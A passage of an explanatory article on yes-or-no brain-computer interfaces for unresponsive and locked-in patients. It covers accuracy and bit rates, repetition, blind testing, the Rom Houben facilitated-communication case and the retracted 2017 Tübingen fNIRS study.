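The recorded voice told the patients which way to move the tone, so, like the woman in the 2006 scan, they showed only that they could follow a command, not that they could answer a question. The two are easy to confuse. Currents' *Listening to the Injured Brain*, an article for neurocritical care specialists, illustrates how EEG systems work with a patient who imagines moving a hand or foot to answer "yes", and then turns to the Columbia laboratory. Nobody asked the patients in the 2026 study such a question.

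Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), which carries Columbia's statement, describes getting answers from patients as a goal not yet reached. Claassen hopes to refine the system so that patients can tell their doctors whether they are in pain or hungry. Participants and their families suggested adding the voice of a loved one and functions for detecting pain, hunger and awareness.

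A next step would be to let a fast tone mean "yes" and a slow tone mean "no", although sleep could again pass for "no" because a patient slows the tone by no longer trying to move the hand. Most of these patients can't confirm the answer with their eyes as the man in Ontario did. A second attempted movement, such as moving the feet, would give "no" its own signal, but a patient a few days past a severe brain injury would have to remember which movement means what.

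## How much one answer tells: speed, errors and repetition

Each of Patient 23's answers took five minutes, and the five that researchers could read were all correct. Some EEG systems produce an answer in seconds, but many of their answers are wrong. Researchers compare such methods using the bit, a unit from information theory. A completely reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

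### The value of a fallible answer

Suppose that researchers read answers correctly with probability p, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and that both are equally prone to error. One answer then carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The first term is the full bit. The other two are zero or negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains because the reading might be wrong. When p is 80%, they are −0.26 and −0.46, which leaves 0.28 bits.

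| Accuracy of one answer | Bits per answer | Bits per minute, with five-minute scans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |

Misreading one answer in ten costs nearly half the information, because nobody knows which of the ten is wrong.

Below 50% accuracy, the formula's result rises again, reaching a full bit at 0%. This makes sense for a patient who always uses the code backwards, since researchers who know this can reverse every answer. If they don't know, the answers mislead them. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, a study of a system with four options, therefore counts any accuracy of 25% or less as no information.

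The formula can also overstate how much information a system conveys. A program that always reports "yes" conveys none, but if "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the questions, the program scores 80% and the formula gives 0.28 bits per answer. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, recommend using mutual information instead when a system or a set of questions favors one answer. This measure accounts for how often each answer occurs and how often each is misread, but estimating those rates requires more data.

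Even an unbiased program conveys less when one answer is much more likely than the other, a problem that *Translating neural signals to text using a Brain-Machine Interface* (2019) describes for letters. Suppose a nurse asks 100 patients a question to which only five would answer "yes", using a system that is right 80% of the time. The system reports "yes" for four of those five, but also for 19 of the other 95, so only four of the 23 "yes" reports (17%) are correct. A surprising answer therefore needs more confirmation than an expected one, although the nurse may misjudge which answer is more likely.

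### Speed and errors together

Dividing the bits an answer conveys by the time it takes gives a rate that reflects both speed and accuracy. Thompson and colleagues found that 38 of 72 articles on brain-computer interfaces for communication reported only accuracy.

Some published rates are very high. *Decoding Imagined Speech and Computer Control using Brain Waves* (2019) reports 21 bits per minute for one participant, about a hundred times the rate of error-free five-minute scans. A computer distinguished rest from imagining a long word with about 95% accuracy in two-second attempts, which are too short to include asking a question.

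In *Assessing Command-Following and Communication With Vibro-Tactile P300 Brain-Computer Interface Tools*, Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2018) fitted 12 vegetative patients with a vibrator on each wrist and a third on the back or shoulder as a distraction. A patient answered "yes" by counting the occasional buzzes on the right wrist, or "no" by counting those on the left. Two patients did well enough on a command test to go on to questions, which took 38 seconds each. The system got 17 of 25 answers right and seven wrong, and reported one as "undetermined".

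Excluding the undetermined answer, 71% were right. That is 0.13 bits per answer and 0.2 bits per minute, the same rate as flawless five-minute scans. The flawless scans would still be more useful. A questioner could ask the same thing seven times in about four and a half minutes and take the majority answer, but it would be wrong more than one time in ten, even if the errors were independent. The theoretical rate assumes long messages and elaborate error-correcting codes, which nobody could expect a patient to use. Twenty-five answers are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, and several of the researchers worked for the companies behind the system.

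*World's fastest brain-computer interface* favors measures that account for how people correct mistakes. One of these measures reserves an option as a backspace. A yes-or-no code then has only one option left for content, so by this measure it conveys no information. This underrates the code, because a patient can correct a mistake if someone asks "Did I get that right?", though the patient has to wait for the question.

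### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to reduce errors is to repeat the question and take the majority answer. If each reading is right 80% of the time, the majority of three readings is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. With five-minute scans, one answer would take 15 minutes for three readings or 25 for five.

If each scan is 80% accurate and a question is asked three times, a unanimous result is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one result is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single scan. Researchers should therefore report the split as well as the majority answer. They can also stop if the first two answers match, since a third could not change the majority.

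Researchers who repeat a question need to decide in advance how many times to ask it and how to combine the answers. Suppose they ask up to three times and stop as soon as they see a "yes". If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being misread, a patient who means "no" every time would still appear to say "yes" in 49% of such attempts.

In *It takes two (seconds)*, Vorreuther, Bastian and colleagues (2023) used fNIRS to measure how much repetition helped in ten healthy women. A voice said "yes" and then, ten seconds later, "no". After the word she wanted, each volunteer spent about two seconds imagining herself ticking off a list and saying "check". Average accuracy was 68% from one attempt, 74% from two and 82% from four, leveling off at 87% after nine. Four attempts gave the most information per minute, 0.13 bits, compared with 0.09 for all ten, because the later attempts took just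 as long but added little.

Repetition did not help everyone. For two of the women, single attempts were right only 49% of the time, and neither exceeded 70% even with all ten attempts combined. *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses* tested 18 healthy volunteers, who answered each question five times. Average accuracy was still only 67% with the better of two blood signals.

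### Errors that repeat themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics of majority voting to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. His proof requires each juror to be right more often than not, and the jurors' errors to be independent. Another work titled *Jury Theorems* calls the independence assumption "highly problematic". That assumption is at least as doubtful for repeated scans, because all the votes come from one patient and one machine.

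Repeating a question within one session does not correct errors caused by fatigue that lasts the whole session. Suppose a patient is alert in 60% of sessions and always answers correctly in those, but is so drowsy in the other 40% that the readings are no better than guesses. The average accuracy is 80%. If researchers ask three times in one session and take the majority answer, accuracy stays at 80%, because the patient is either alert or drowsy throughout. Asking once in each of three sessions would raise it to 89.6%, provided that the patient's alertness in one session is independent of alertness in the others.

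Real patients do fluctuate in this way. Guger and colleagues questioned two patients, one of whom scored 80% on the command test in one session, no more than 5% in the next session about two weeks later, and 100% in the session after that. *Care and Neurorehabilitation in the Disorder of Consciousness* describes patients who were tested six times a day and followed an object with their eyes more often in the morning than in the afternoon. They were least likely to respond at 2 p.m. Three scans in a row after lunch could therefore all fall in a period when the patient is less responsive.

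A lasting bias can make repetition harmful. Suppose a system reads every "yes" correctly but only 40% of the "no" answers, perhaps because the patient tends to keep imagining tennis. Its average accuracy is 70%. If each question is asked five times and the majority answer is taken, every "yes" is still read correctly, but only 32% of the "no" answers are, and average accuracy falls to 66%. The results would also look more convincing, since most of the five readings would agree.

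Repetition is no help with a misunderstood question either, since the patient can give the same reply every time.

### When the result is "no readable answer"

Patient 23's blank scan shows why researchers need a third possible result besides "yes" and "no". Suppose one scan in six is blank and all the readable answers are right. Each scan then delivers 0.83 bits on average. If a program had to turn the blanks into "yes" or "no", half of those guesses would be right, and the overall accuracy would be about 92%. But each scan would deliver only 0.59 bits on average, because nobody could tell the guesses from the real answers.

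Researchers can also withhold an answer when the signal is weak or when repeated answers disagree. For example, they might ask every question twice and accept only matching answers. At 80% accuracy, with independent errors, both readings are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. The readings disagree the remaining 32% of the time, and the researchers report no answer. This reduces wrong answers from 20% to 4% of questions but doubles the scanning.

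How often a program should withhold an answer depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a rule that Chow proposed in 1970. If withholding an answer is one-fifth as harmful as giving a wrong one, the program should report "yes" only when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, and "no" only when it is below 20%. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as none, the thresholds become 90% and 10%. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) explains that, with two options, withholding is never the better choice if it does more than half as much harm as an error, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

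This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it works only if the program estimates the probabilities well. A few minutes of localizer data from an injured brain may not be enough for that. The system that Guger and colleagues used was designed to withhold any answer that was not statistically significant, yet it withheld only one out of 25 and got seven wrong. A stricter threshold might have withheld some of these wrong answers, but probably some correct ones too.

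### What the patient cannot say

Even a perfectly read answer conveys only a yes or a no. The researcher picks the topic and the wording of each question. A patient who is worried about his dog can say so only if someone asks about it. If the question is "Are you comfortable?", it could refer to the mattress, the room temperature or the patient's state of mind, and the patient can't ask which.

Some yes-or-no questions leave out the answer a patient wants to give. For example, a patient who wants quiet can't say so when asked, "Do you want the television on instead of the radio?" If he answers "no", someone may turn on the radio. If he refuses to answer, the team will only see a scan with no response.

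Each answer could carry more information if patients had more than two options. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, six healthy volunteers used fNIRS to choose among four answers. Accuracy was 62.5% from one attempt and 85% from four attempts combined. By the general version of the formula, a choice among four equally likely options at 85% accuracy carries 1.15 bits, compared with 0.39 for a choice between two. One of the four could be "none of these", which would let a patient reject the question. But the patient would have more to remember, and the researcher would still write the other three answers.

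### Finding a heavy blanket

Suppose a heavy blanket is pressing on a man's left foot, and a team tries to find out what is wrong using five-minute scans. They plan four questions:

1. "Are you uncomfortable?" If the answer is "no", they stop.
2. "Is the problem in your body?" If "no", they ask about noise and light instead.
3. "Is it below your waist?" If "no", they ask about his head, chest and arms.
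4. "Is it on your left side?"

If he answers "yes" to all four, the team has narrowed the problem to his left leg or foot. The questions take 20 minutes, and two localizer scans add another ten. If each reading is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, repeating the questions has these effects:

| Plan | Question scans | Total scanning time | Chance that all four answers are read correctly |
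|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each question once | 4 | 30 minutes | 41% |
| Majority of three for each | 12 | 70 minutes | 64% |
| Majority of five for each | 20 | 110 minutes | 79% |

Few patients could keep up the imagery for 110 minutes, and tiredness would undermine the assumption that errors are independent. Repeating the first question matters most, because a false "no" there would end the conversation and leave the patient's need unmet.

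The second question is ambiguous, so it can mislead the team even if they read every answer correctly. The blanket is in the room, but he feels it in his foot, so he could reasonably answer either way. If he chooses "no", the team goes on to ask about noise and light. He can truthfully answer "no" to both, and they may conclude that nothing is wrong. Asking "Have we missed something?" at the end would take one more scan and give him a way to object.

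Even if everything goes well, the team never gets the word "blanket" from the patient, so someone still has to look at his left leg. That takes a few seconds, and if nothing were wrong there, it would also reveal a misreading.

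## Testing the channel on questions with known answers

Most questions about pain or wishes are hard to check because only the patient knows the answer. Researchers therefore have to test the channel first with questions whose answers they already know, and rely on answers they can't check only if the patient passes.

The test is valid only if whoever reads the data doesn't know the right answers. The team must also fix its analysis before it sees any data, and count every attempt, including blank scans and abandoned sessions. These are ordinary rules of experimental science, but a famous case from Belgium shows how serious the consequences can be when a team applies them late.

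### Who was typing for Rom Houben?

A car accident in 1983 deprived Rom Houben's brain of oxygen for several minutes, and his doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. More than 20 years later, Steven Laureys, the Liège neurologist whose group later ran the 2010 fMRI study with Cambridge, saw signs of consciousness in Houben's brain scans. The team looked for a way to communicate with him. According to Laureys, Houben could at first answer yes-or-no questions by pressing buttons with his toes, but his spastic paralysis made this unreliable.

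Houben then began to "type" with a facilitator, who guided his hand along a keyboard and tried to feel and amplify his tiny movements. In November 2009, news media around the world showed the two of them producing elaborate sentences and reported that he was writing a book.

This method is called facilitated communication, and controlled experiments in the 1990s had already shown repeatedly that the words came from the facilitator. Critics also noticed that in some of the videos Houben's eyes were closed while his finger hit the right keys.

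Laureys had tried to check. He told an interviewer that he had shown Houben his car keys and that the first word Houben typed to him was "key". He told The Times that he had shown Houben objects while the two were alone. But in KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010), he conceded that the facilitator may have been in the room and seen the keys. If so, the test could not show whether the word came from Houben or the facilitator.

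He says he tried several times to confirm the result with the same facilitator, but got typed replies such as "I don't want to do the test" or "You don't trust me". A patient might well feel that way, but a channel hasn't passed a test if every attempt to test it produces a refusal.

The proper test took place on February 4, 2010, with a different facilitator. Three members of SKEPP, a Belgian skeptics' organization that advised on the test and ran some of it, described it in Skeptical Inquirer (2010). At the beginning and end, the testers held an ordinary conversation with Houben, and the typing seemed to work well. In between, they sent the facilitator out of the room, showed Houben a large printed word and read it aloud to him several times. When the facilitator came back, the pair typed a real word, but the wrong one. The same thing happened with a simple drawing.

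The testers also blocked the facilitator's view of the keyboard in the middle of an answer, and the typing turned to gibberish and soon stopped. This is perhaps the most telling result, since Houben typed with his eyes closed most of the time and blocking the facilitator's view should not have affected him. Finally, a psychologist from Laureys's team played words to Houben through headphones, and the pair could not type those either.

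A patient who could not hear or understand would also have failed to name the word, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of who was typing. But the typing was fluent when the facilitator knew what was going on and failed when she did not, which shows that the words came from her.

She was probably sincere. Skeptical Inquirer describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues in which people had to answer questions at random. The participants still tended to answer correctly, and afterwards denied that their knowledge had influenced them. In another experiment, healthy volunteers played the patient, but only the facilitators heard the questions. The pairs answered correctly more often than chance would predict, and more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

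Houben's usual facilitator kept her faith in the method because it had produced things she did not know. According to Science-Based Medicine, a blog by physicians, his mother told the testers by phone that the typing had sometimes contained answers only her son could have known. This understandably persuaded her, but nobody had defined in advance what would count as a hit or counted the misses, and a few striking coincidences are likely over two years of typing.

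SKEPP stressed that the test was about the typing. It did not settle whether Houben was conscious. In a later interview with Scientific American, Laureys still said the scans showed clear signs of consciousness. If he is right, Houben may have had to listen while someone else spoke in his name.

### Keeping the reader of a scan honest

In facilitated communication, the facilitator can unintentionally produce the answers by guiding the patient's finger. Nobody can direct blood flow to a patient's supplementary motor area in the same way, but someone still has to interpret the recording, and an analyst who knows the right answers can unintentionally interpret it to match them.

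Suppose the analyst knows that the patient's father is called Alexander. The "Alexander" scan shows a weak tennis pattern, and she calls it a "yes". The "Thomas" scan shows an equally weak tennis pattern, but it looks like noise to her, so she calls it unreadable. Each call is defensible on its own, but together they add a correct answer to the record and leave out an error.

To prevent this, a relative could write the questions and give the answers to someone outside the team. That person would make half of the correct answers "yes" and half "no", shuffle the order, and keep the answers secret until the analyst has committed to a reading of every scan. The analyst should get only numbered scans, without the questions, because anyone can guess the answer to "Are you in a supermarket?". The order has to be random because a patient who switches mental images from one scan to the next could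 get a perfect score on a list that alternates between "yes" and "no".

The person asking can also give away the answer. A patient's sister who reads out a false name for their father may hesitate or sound amused, and a patient who did not follow the question could pick up on that. Recording the questions in advance helps only if the true and false versions sound alike, so a stranger's voice is safer, although a familiar one might hold the patient's attention better.

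Fixing the analysis in advance means writing down which brain regions or electrodes will count, how weak a signal must be to be recorded as "no readable answer", how many questions the team will ask, and what score is a pass. Otherwise, the team can later find a rule that makes almost any set of wrong answers look correct. This may have happened with the woman in New York who seemed to pick the card suit after the right one.

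Researchers can also check whether their analysis finds success where there is none by shuffling the labels, so that "yes" and "no" no longer correspond to anything the patient did, and running the analysis again. Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, tried this with the statistical test from a since-retracted paper on ALS patients. The difference between "yes" and "no" was significant in all ten shuffles.

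The last rule, counting every attempt, applies to patients and methods as well as to single answers. If a hospital asks ten patients five questions each, and none of them can answer, there is a 27% chance that at least one will get all five right by luck, and a report on that patient alone would look impressive.

Trying several methods on the same patient also raises the chance of a false positive. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, a patient who takes four independent tests has a 19% chance of passing at least one by luck. But using only one method can miss a real response. Gibson and colleagues describe one minimally conscious patient who showed no significant activity on the fMRI tasks but a clear response to imagined movement on EEG (p = 0.004). An fMRI test alone would have missed him. Researchers should keep trying several methods, report them all, and require a stronger result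 from each.

### How many right answers are enough

If each of Patient 23's five readable answers in the 2010 study had been a coin toss, the chance of all five being right would have been one in 32 (3%). If the blank scan counts as a failure, he got five out of six right. Coin tosses would do at least this well seven times in 64 (11%), because six of the 64 possible sequences contain exactly five correct answers and one contains six. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%, so the result meets that standard only if the blank scan is excluded.

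For this patient, 1 in 32 is the better figure. The experimenters in the 2010 study did not know the answers, so they had no way to favor correct ones by leaving out a scan. If they had known, they could have discarded a scan because it seemed to show a wrong answer.

 Even 1 in 32 is a little cautious, because random noise would rarely produce five clear patterns that resemble a man's own localizer scans.

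For the two vegetative patients whom Guger and colleagues questioned, the result also falls below the usual 5% threshold only if an undetermined answer is left out. They got 17 of the other 24 questions right, and guessing would do at least that well 3.2% of the time. Counting the undetermined answer as a miss makes the score 17 of 25 and raises the figure to 5.4%.

On a test as short as ten questions, a patient can make only one error and still score significantly above chance. A guesser gets at least nine right 1% of the time, but at least eight right 5.5% of the time. Spüler criticizes another group's claim of communication with completely locked-in patients because it rested on ten trials, and he calculates that the accuracies were not significantly above chance.

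Doing better than chance is also a low bar. A channel that is right 60% of the time meets it but is too unreliable to base a treatment on. It is more useful to estimate the lowest accuracy that could plausibly have produced the test results. If all n answers were correct, the usual 95% lower bound is the nth root of 0.05, the accuracy at which a perfect run would happen 5% of the time.

| Perfect run | Scanning time at five minutes per answer | 95% lower bound on accuracy |
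|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 25 minutes | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 50 minutes | 74% |
| 14 of 14 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 81% |
| 29 of 29 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 4 hours 55 minutes | 95% |

Patient 23's channel may have been nearly perfect, but five answers are too few to rule out a channel that is right only slightly more than half the time. Fifty-nine answers are enough only if the patient makes no mistakes. With one error, the number needed rises to 93.

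Few patients with a severe brain injury could do five hours of imagery, and if the sessions were spread over several days, the channel might change between them. A fast EEG system could get through 59 questions in under 15 minutes, which would make the channel far easier to test. So far, though, such systems have made too many errors with these patients to come anywhere near a perfect run.

### What the decoder learned from

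A known-answer test can show that the answers are right more often than chance, but it does not always show that the patient chose them. That depends partly on how the researchers trained the decoder.

In the 2010 study, the templates came from commands, so nothing about true or false went into them.

In the 2026 EEG study by du Bois and colleagues, the decoder learned from the answers themselves, so it could have used anything that distinguished the "yes" questions from the "no" questions, including the brain's automatic reaction to hearing something true or false.

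In the paired questions about the patient's name, every "yes" version contained the patient's own name and every "no" version contained someone else's. People's brains tend to respond differently to their own name, whether or not they are trying to answer. A decoder trained on such pairs could therefore score well by detecting this response, even if the patient imagined nothing.

This is an inference from the way the decoder was trained, and the study's results neither confirm it nor rule it out. It is worth taking seriously because speech processing in an injured brain doesn't show that the patient is aware of the speech. According to Scientific American's *How Doctors Peer into the Minds of Vegetative Patients*, the researchers stopped looking for responses to sentences and turned to commands because the brain processes speech automatically. A 2026 study, *Residual Language Abilities Correlate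 With Diagnosis and Prognosis in Patients*, also found that patients with disorders of consciousness had kept some ability to process language.

Direct evidence about true and false sentences is scarcer. Crone, Ladurner and colleagues (2011), in *Deactivation of the Default Mode Network as a Marker of Impaired Consciousness*, scanned 25 patients and 25 healthy people while they only listened to sentences such as "strawberries are red" and "strawberries are blue". All but three of the patients showed activity in a hearing and speech region. The researchers found no difference between true and false sentences, which counts somewhat against the worry. But they report this only for the default mode network, a group of regions that becomes less active when people attend to something, and fMRI can miss brief reactions that EEG detects.

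du Bois and colleagues took some precautions. They put the questions in random order, balanced the wording, and ignored the first 400 milliseconds after each question. They also argue that the sounds were too brief to explain sustained differences in the recordings. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the accuracies they report are peaks, each taken from a window of one or two seconds. A difference would not have to last long to produce one.

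A decoder that detects familiar names may give correct answers to questions about names, but there is no reason to expect it to work on "Do you want the radio on?", where the patient hears the same words whether the answer is yes or no. It would still output a "yes" or a "no". Even if some automatic reaction did track what the patient wants, the patient would not have decided to tell anyone.

The most informative control is to reverse the code without retraining the decoder. Suppose the decoder reads 80% of answers correctly when imagining the left arm means "yes". The researchers then tell the patient that the left arm means "no". If the decoder was detecting imagined movement, its output flips and it scores about 20%. If it was detecting a reaction to truth or familiarity, it still scores about 80%, because the questions have not changed. A score near 50% would be hard to interpret, since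 the patient may have forgotten the new rule on half the questions or stopped answering. Du Bois and colleagues plan to vary the code between "yes" and "no" in future work.

Another control is to play the same questions and ask the patient only to listen. The review *Mindsight* illustrates a similar comparison. People heard a series of names either passively or while counting one of them, and the brain response was strongest when they counted their own name. If a decoder did just as well on the listening runs as on the answering runs, the patient's choice would probably be contributing little. This control is imperfect because patients may still answer when asked only to listen.

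The questions can also be written so that a familiar name doesn't always mean "yes". If the patient's father is Alexander and his brother is Peter, "Is your father's name Peter?" is a fairer "no" question than one with a stranger's name, because the "yes" and "no" questions then both contain a familiar name. Another option is a negative question such as "Is your father's name something other than Alexander?" The right answer is "no" even though the name is his father's, but the sentence is harder to understand. A pause of several seconds between the question and the cue to answer would also give automatic reactions time to fade, though the patient would have more to remember.

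Training on commands avoids most of this trouble but has its own problems. A decoder may learn the brain's reaction to the word "tennis" instead of the imagery, or the activity may look different when the patient has to choose what to imagine. In either case the decoder will probably fail on the questions, and the team will wrongly conclude that the patient can't answer. That error is serious, but the known-answer questions reveal the decoder's failure, which they can't do if it gets every name right for the wrong reason.

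### One "yes" to a question nobody can check

Suppose a patient has passed, and the team knows that it reads his answers correctly 80% of the time, with "yes" and "no" equally prone to error. It asks whether he wants the radio on, and the scan shows "yes". The probability that he means "yes" depends on how likely that was before the scan. Bayes' rule gives

probability after = (accuracy × prior) ÷ [accuracy × prior + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − prior)],

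where the prior is the probability beforehand. If the family has no idea what he would like, the prior is 50%, and the "yes" raises it to 80%. If he has always hated the radio, the family might put the prior at 10%. The same scan then raises it only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. He probably still wants quiet.

If the errors are independent, each further "yes" multiplies the odds by four. With a prior of 10%, a second "yes" raises the probability to 64% and a third to 88%. With a prior of 50%, two "yes" answers raise it to 94%.

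The accuracy is uncertain, especially after a short test. If the only evidence is a perfect score on five questions, the true accuracy could be as low as 55%, and one "yes" would then raise the 10% prior to just 12%. After a perfect score on 59 questions, one "yes" would raise the same prior to 68% even at the lower bound for accuracy.

Average accuracy can also hide a difference between the two answers. A system that reads 95% of this patient's "yes" answers correctly but only 65% of his "no" answers still averages 80%. But a "yes" result raises the 10% prior to only 23%, because many "yes" results are misread "no" answers. A "no" result is strong evidence. The known-answer test therefore needs plenty of questions of each kind, and the team should report the two error rates separately.

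The same reasoning applies to whether the patient can answer at all. The 2026 review *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a study that found covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients who showed none in their behavior, and not everyone who follows commands can answer questions. Suppose that 10% of behaviorally unresponsive patients can answer, with 90% accuracy, and the rest produce random results. After five right answers out of five, the probability that a particular patient can answer is 68%. After ten out of ten, it is over 97%. The starting probability should be much higher for a patient who has already produced two clear localizer patterns. If it is 50%, five right answers out of five raise it to 95%.

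People will disagree about the prior probability of each answer. A patient's wife and brother may have different ideas of what he would want, and a relative who dislikes an answer can decide afterwards that it was improbable. It would help if everyone wrote down an estimate before the scan. The team can then report the channel's answer and its accuracy, and each person can combine these with their own estimate.

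### What a right answer about a name leaves open

This arithmetic assumes that accuracy on known-answer questions carries over to the question the team cares about. This is the weakest assumption in the reasoning, and asking more questions about names will not strengthen it.

The question "Have you slept worse this week than last week?" requires the patient to understand a longer sentence, remember both weeks and compare them. A patient with amnesia who still knows his father's name could answer it wrong even if the signal is clear.

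Insight into one's own impairments is another separate ability. After some strokes, people who can talk normally and know their own names sincerely insist that a paralyzed arm works. A patient in a scanner could have the same condition, and his answers about his body could then be wrong even if researchers read them perfectly.

Western News' *researchers unresponsive patient communicates after 12 years of silence* (2013) reports that one of the patients who answered by directing his attention did so at two hospital visits five months apart, and that he was aware of his surroundings. The repeat visit makes a lucky session an unlikely explanation. The article also concludes that he could "maintain coherent thoughts and lead a rich mental life". He may have, but knowing his name and that he was in a hospital is weak evidence for it. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* is more cautious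 and asks what "communicate" means for patients whose language is impaired.

Researchers can narrow the gap with questions that are still checkable but resemble the uncheckable one more closely:

| Question | How to check it | What a right answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you lying on your back?" | Look | Awareness of the present situation |
| "Do apples grow on lamp posts?" | Common knowledge | Understanding of a sentence the patient has probably never heard |
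| "Did I say your daughter is coming today?", ten minutes after saying it | The team's notes | New memory |
| "Is the cloth on your hand cold?" | Touch the cloth | Reporting a sensation |
| "Can you lift your right arm?" | Bedside examination | Some insight into the injury |
| "Do you want the radio on?" and later "Do you want it quiet?" | See whether the answers fit together | A preference stable enough to survive rewording |

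The questions in the 2026 EEG study, which du Bois and colleagues adapted from a standard test for cognitive impairment and from British clinical guidelines, already covered part of this range. However, the accuracy of the answers is too uncertain to show which abilities any one patient had kept.

The question about the cloth seems especially useful because the patient has to consult a sensation, as he would to answer many uncheckable questions, while the researcher knows what caused it. But a patient who has lost feeling in that hand may give an honest wrong answer, and a right answer about cold does not guarantee a right answer about thirst or dread. The radio questions test only consistency, and a patient who misunderstands "radio" both times may be consistently wrong.

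Asking ten questions of each of these kinds in the scanner would take five hours, so a team has to choose the kinds that test the abilities a patient needs to answer its real question. For example, a patient needs little memory of last week to say whether he wants the radio on now, but he relies on it heavily to say whether he has been unhappy since he changed wards.

The checks also need to take place in the same session as the uncheckable question. *Do Patients Thought to Lack Consciousness Retain the Capacity* describes a patient who was scanned at two visits two years apart and showed signs of following commands at only one of them. The researchers could not tell whether his arousal had fluctuated or his condition had changed. Even within one session, a patient may answer three questions about his family and then fall asleep, which would make the result of the fourth scan random. The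 protocol in London, Ontario, starts with obvious questions, but it would be safer to ask another one after the questions about pain and safety. If the patient gets that one wrong, the team can't tell when he fell asleep and should ask the others again on another day.

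## Completely locked-in patients: claims, retraction and implants

Doctors usually presume that a completely locked-in person with ALS is aware, because that person was communicating until recently. In a 2017 paper, a group in Tübingen, Germany, claimed to have restored yes-or-no communication with four people who were completely or almost completely paralyzed. The journal retracted the paper two years later. Some of the same researchers have since reported that a man with electrodes in his brain could spell sentences, and the evidence for this is considerably better than for the 2017 claim.

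### How ALS ends in complete paralysis

ALS reaches different muscles at different times, so patients tend to lose one way of communicating after another. Patient B in the 2017 study was diagnosed in May 2011 and was on a ventilator three months later. He first used a speech device in his throat and then, from April 2012, an eye tracker to select things on a screen by looking at them. After December 2013 he could no longer use the eye tracker. His family taught him to look right for "yes" and left for "no", but his eye movements varied too much to interpret, and by August 2014 they could not communicate with him.

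Patients reach this stage only if they accept a ventilator when their breathing muscles fail. *Boosting brain–computer interfaces with functional electrical stimulation* contrasts them with people locked in by a brainstem stroke or injury, whose condition generally stays the same or improves somewhat.

It is reasonable to presume that these patients are aware, since ALS mainly attacks the nerve cells that control movement, but this is hard to check. According to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, doctors cannot diagnose a completely locked-in patient's state of consciousness from behavior, or can do so only after a long delay. Some people with ALS also develop degeneration of the frontal and temporal lobes, which affects thinking.

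The EEG gives another reason for doubt. In three of the four patients in the 2017 study, the dominant resting rhythm was below 8 cycles per second, slower than the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 13) typical of a relaxed, awake adult. Spüler suggests that the slowing could reflect impaired thinking or an altered state of consciousness, which would explain why earlier attempts to communicate had failed. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, the case series on late-stage ALS mentioned earlier, appears from its title to support the same interpretation. However, a slow rhythm is only indirect evidence and can't show what a particular patient understands.

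### Thinking "ja" or "nein"

Niels Birbaumer, who led the Tübingen group, had built a brain-operated speller for people with ALS in the late 1990s. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* describes how users learned to select letters by shifting slow voltages in their EEG, at about five seconds per shift. These users could still move their eyes. When such systems failed with completely locked-in patients, Birbaumer and a colleague proposed that people who can no longer act on the world may lose the ability to direct their thoughts toward a goal.

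Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, tried to require as little deliberate effort from patients as possible. They played statements such as "Your husband's name is Joachim" in the voice of a relative or caregiver. The patient had 15 seconds to think "ja, ja" or "nein, nein", without picturing the word or imagining its sound. The researchers reasoned that agreeing with a familiar statement is nearly automatic, like nodding in conversation.

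That is a very different approach from the tennis code. In the previous section, an automatic reaction to true sentences was a possible flaw in a decoder, but here it was close to what the researchers wanted to detect. Even a perfect decoder might have detected that a statement seemed true to the patient without the patient choosing to tell anyone.

The four patients were two women aged 68 and 76, a man aged 61, and a woman aged 24 whom the researchers described as "on the verge" of complete paralysis. They wore fNIRS caps with eight light sources and eight detectors, which gave 20 measuring channels over the front and middle of the head. A session took nine minutes and contained ten true statements and ten false ones. The researchers used these sessions to train a computer to tell the two kinds of response apart. Once it was accurate enough, it announced its reading after each statement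 ("Your answer was recognized as yes"). The researchers waited until this stage to present open statements such as "You have back pain".

They reported correct response rates above 70%. Their results for the sessions with spoken feedback, including the open statements, need careful reading:

| Patient | Days above the chance threshold | Statements in the above-threshold results | Published accuracy |
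|---|---|---|---|
| F (68) | 3 of 4 | 120 of 200 | 78.6% |
| G (76) | 4 of 5 | 80 of 160 | 78.8% |
| B (61) | 2 of 2 | 120 of 120 | 75.8% |
| W (24) | 1 of 3 | 20 of 80 | 70.0% |

The published accuracies average only the sessions that beat the threshold for chance, which excludes 220 of the 560 statements. If the computer was guessing on those, its overall accuracy was about 66%. Patient W's figure comes from 20 statements, of which the computer got 14 right. The probability of getting at least 14 right by guessing is about 6%.

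The figures for the other three patients also include responses to open statements, which had no known correct answer. The researchers judged these responses by whether they were plausible, stayed the same over time, fitted what the family thought, and agreed with each other. These criteria are reasonable, but a response that matches the family's opinion hasn't been verified in the way an answer about a husband's name can be.

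### "I love to live"

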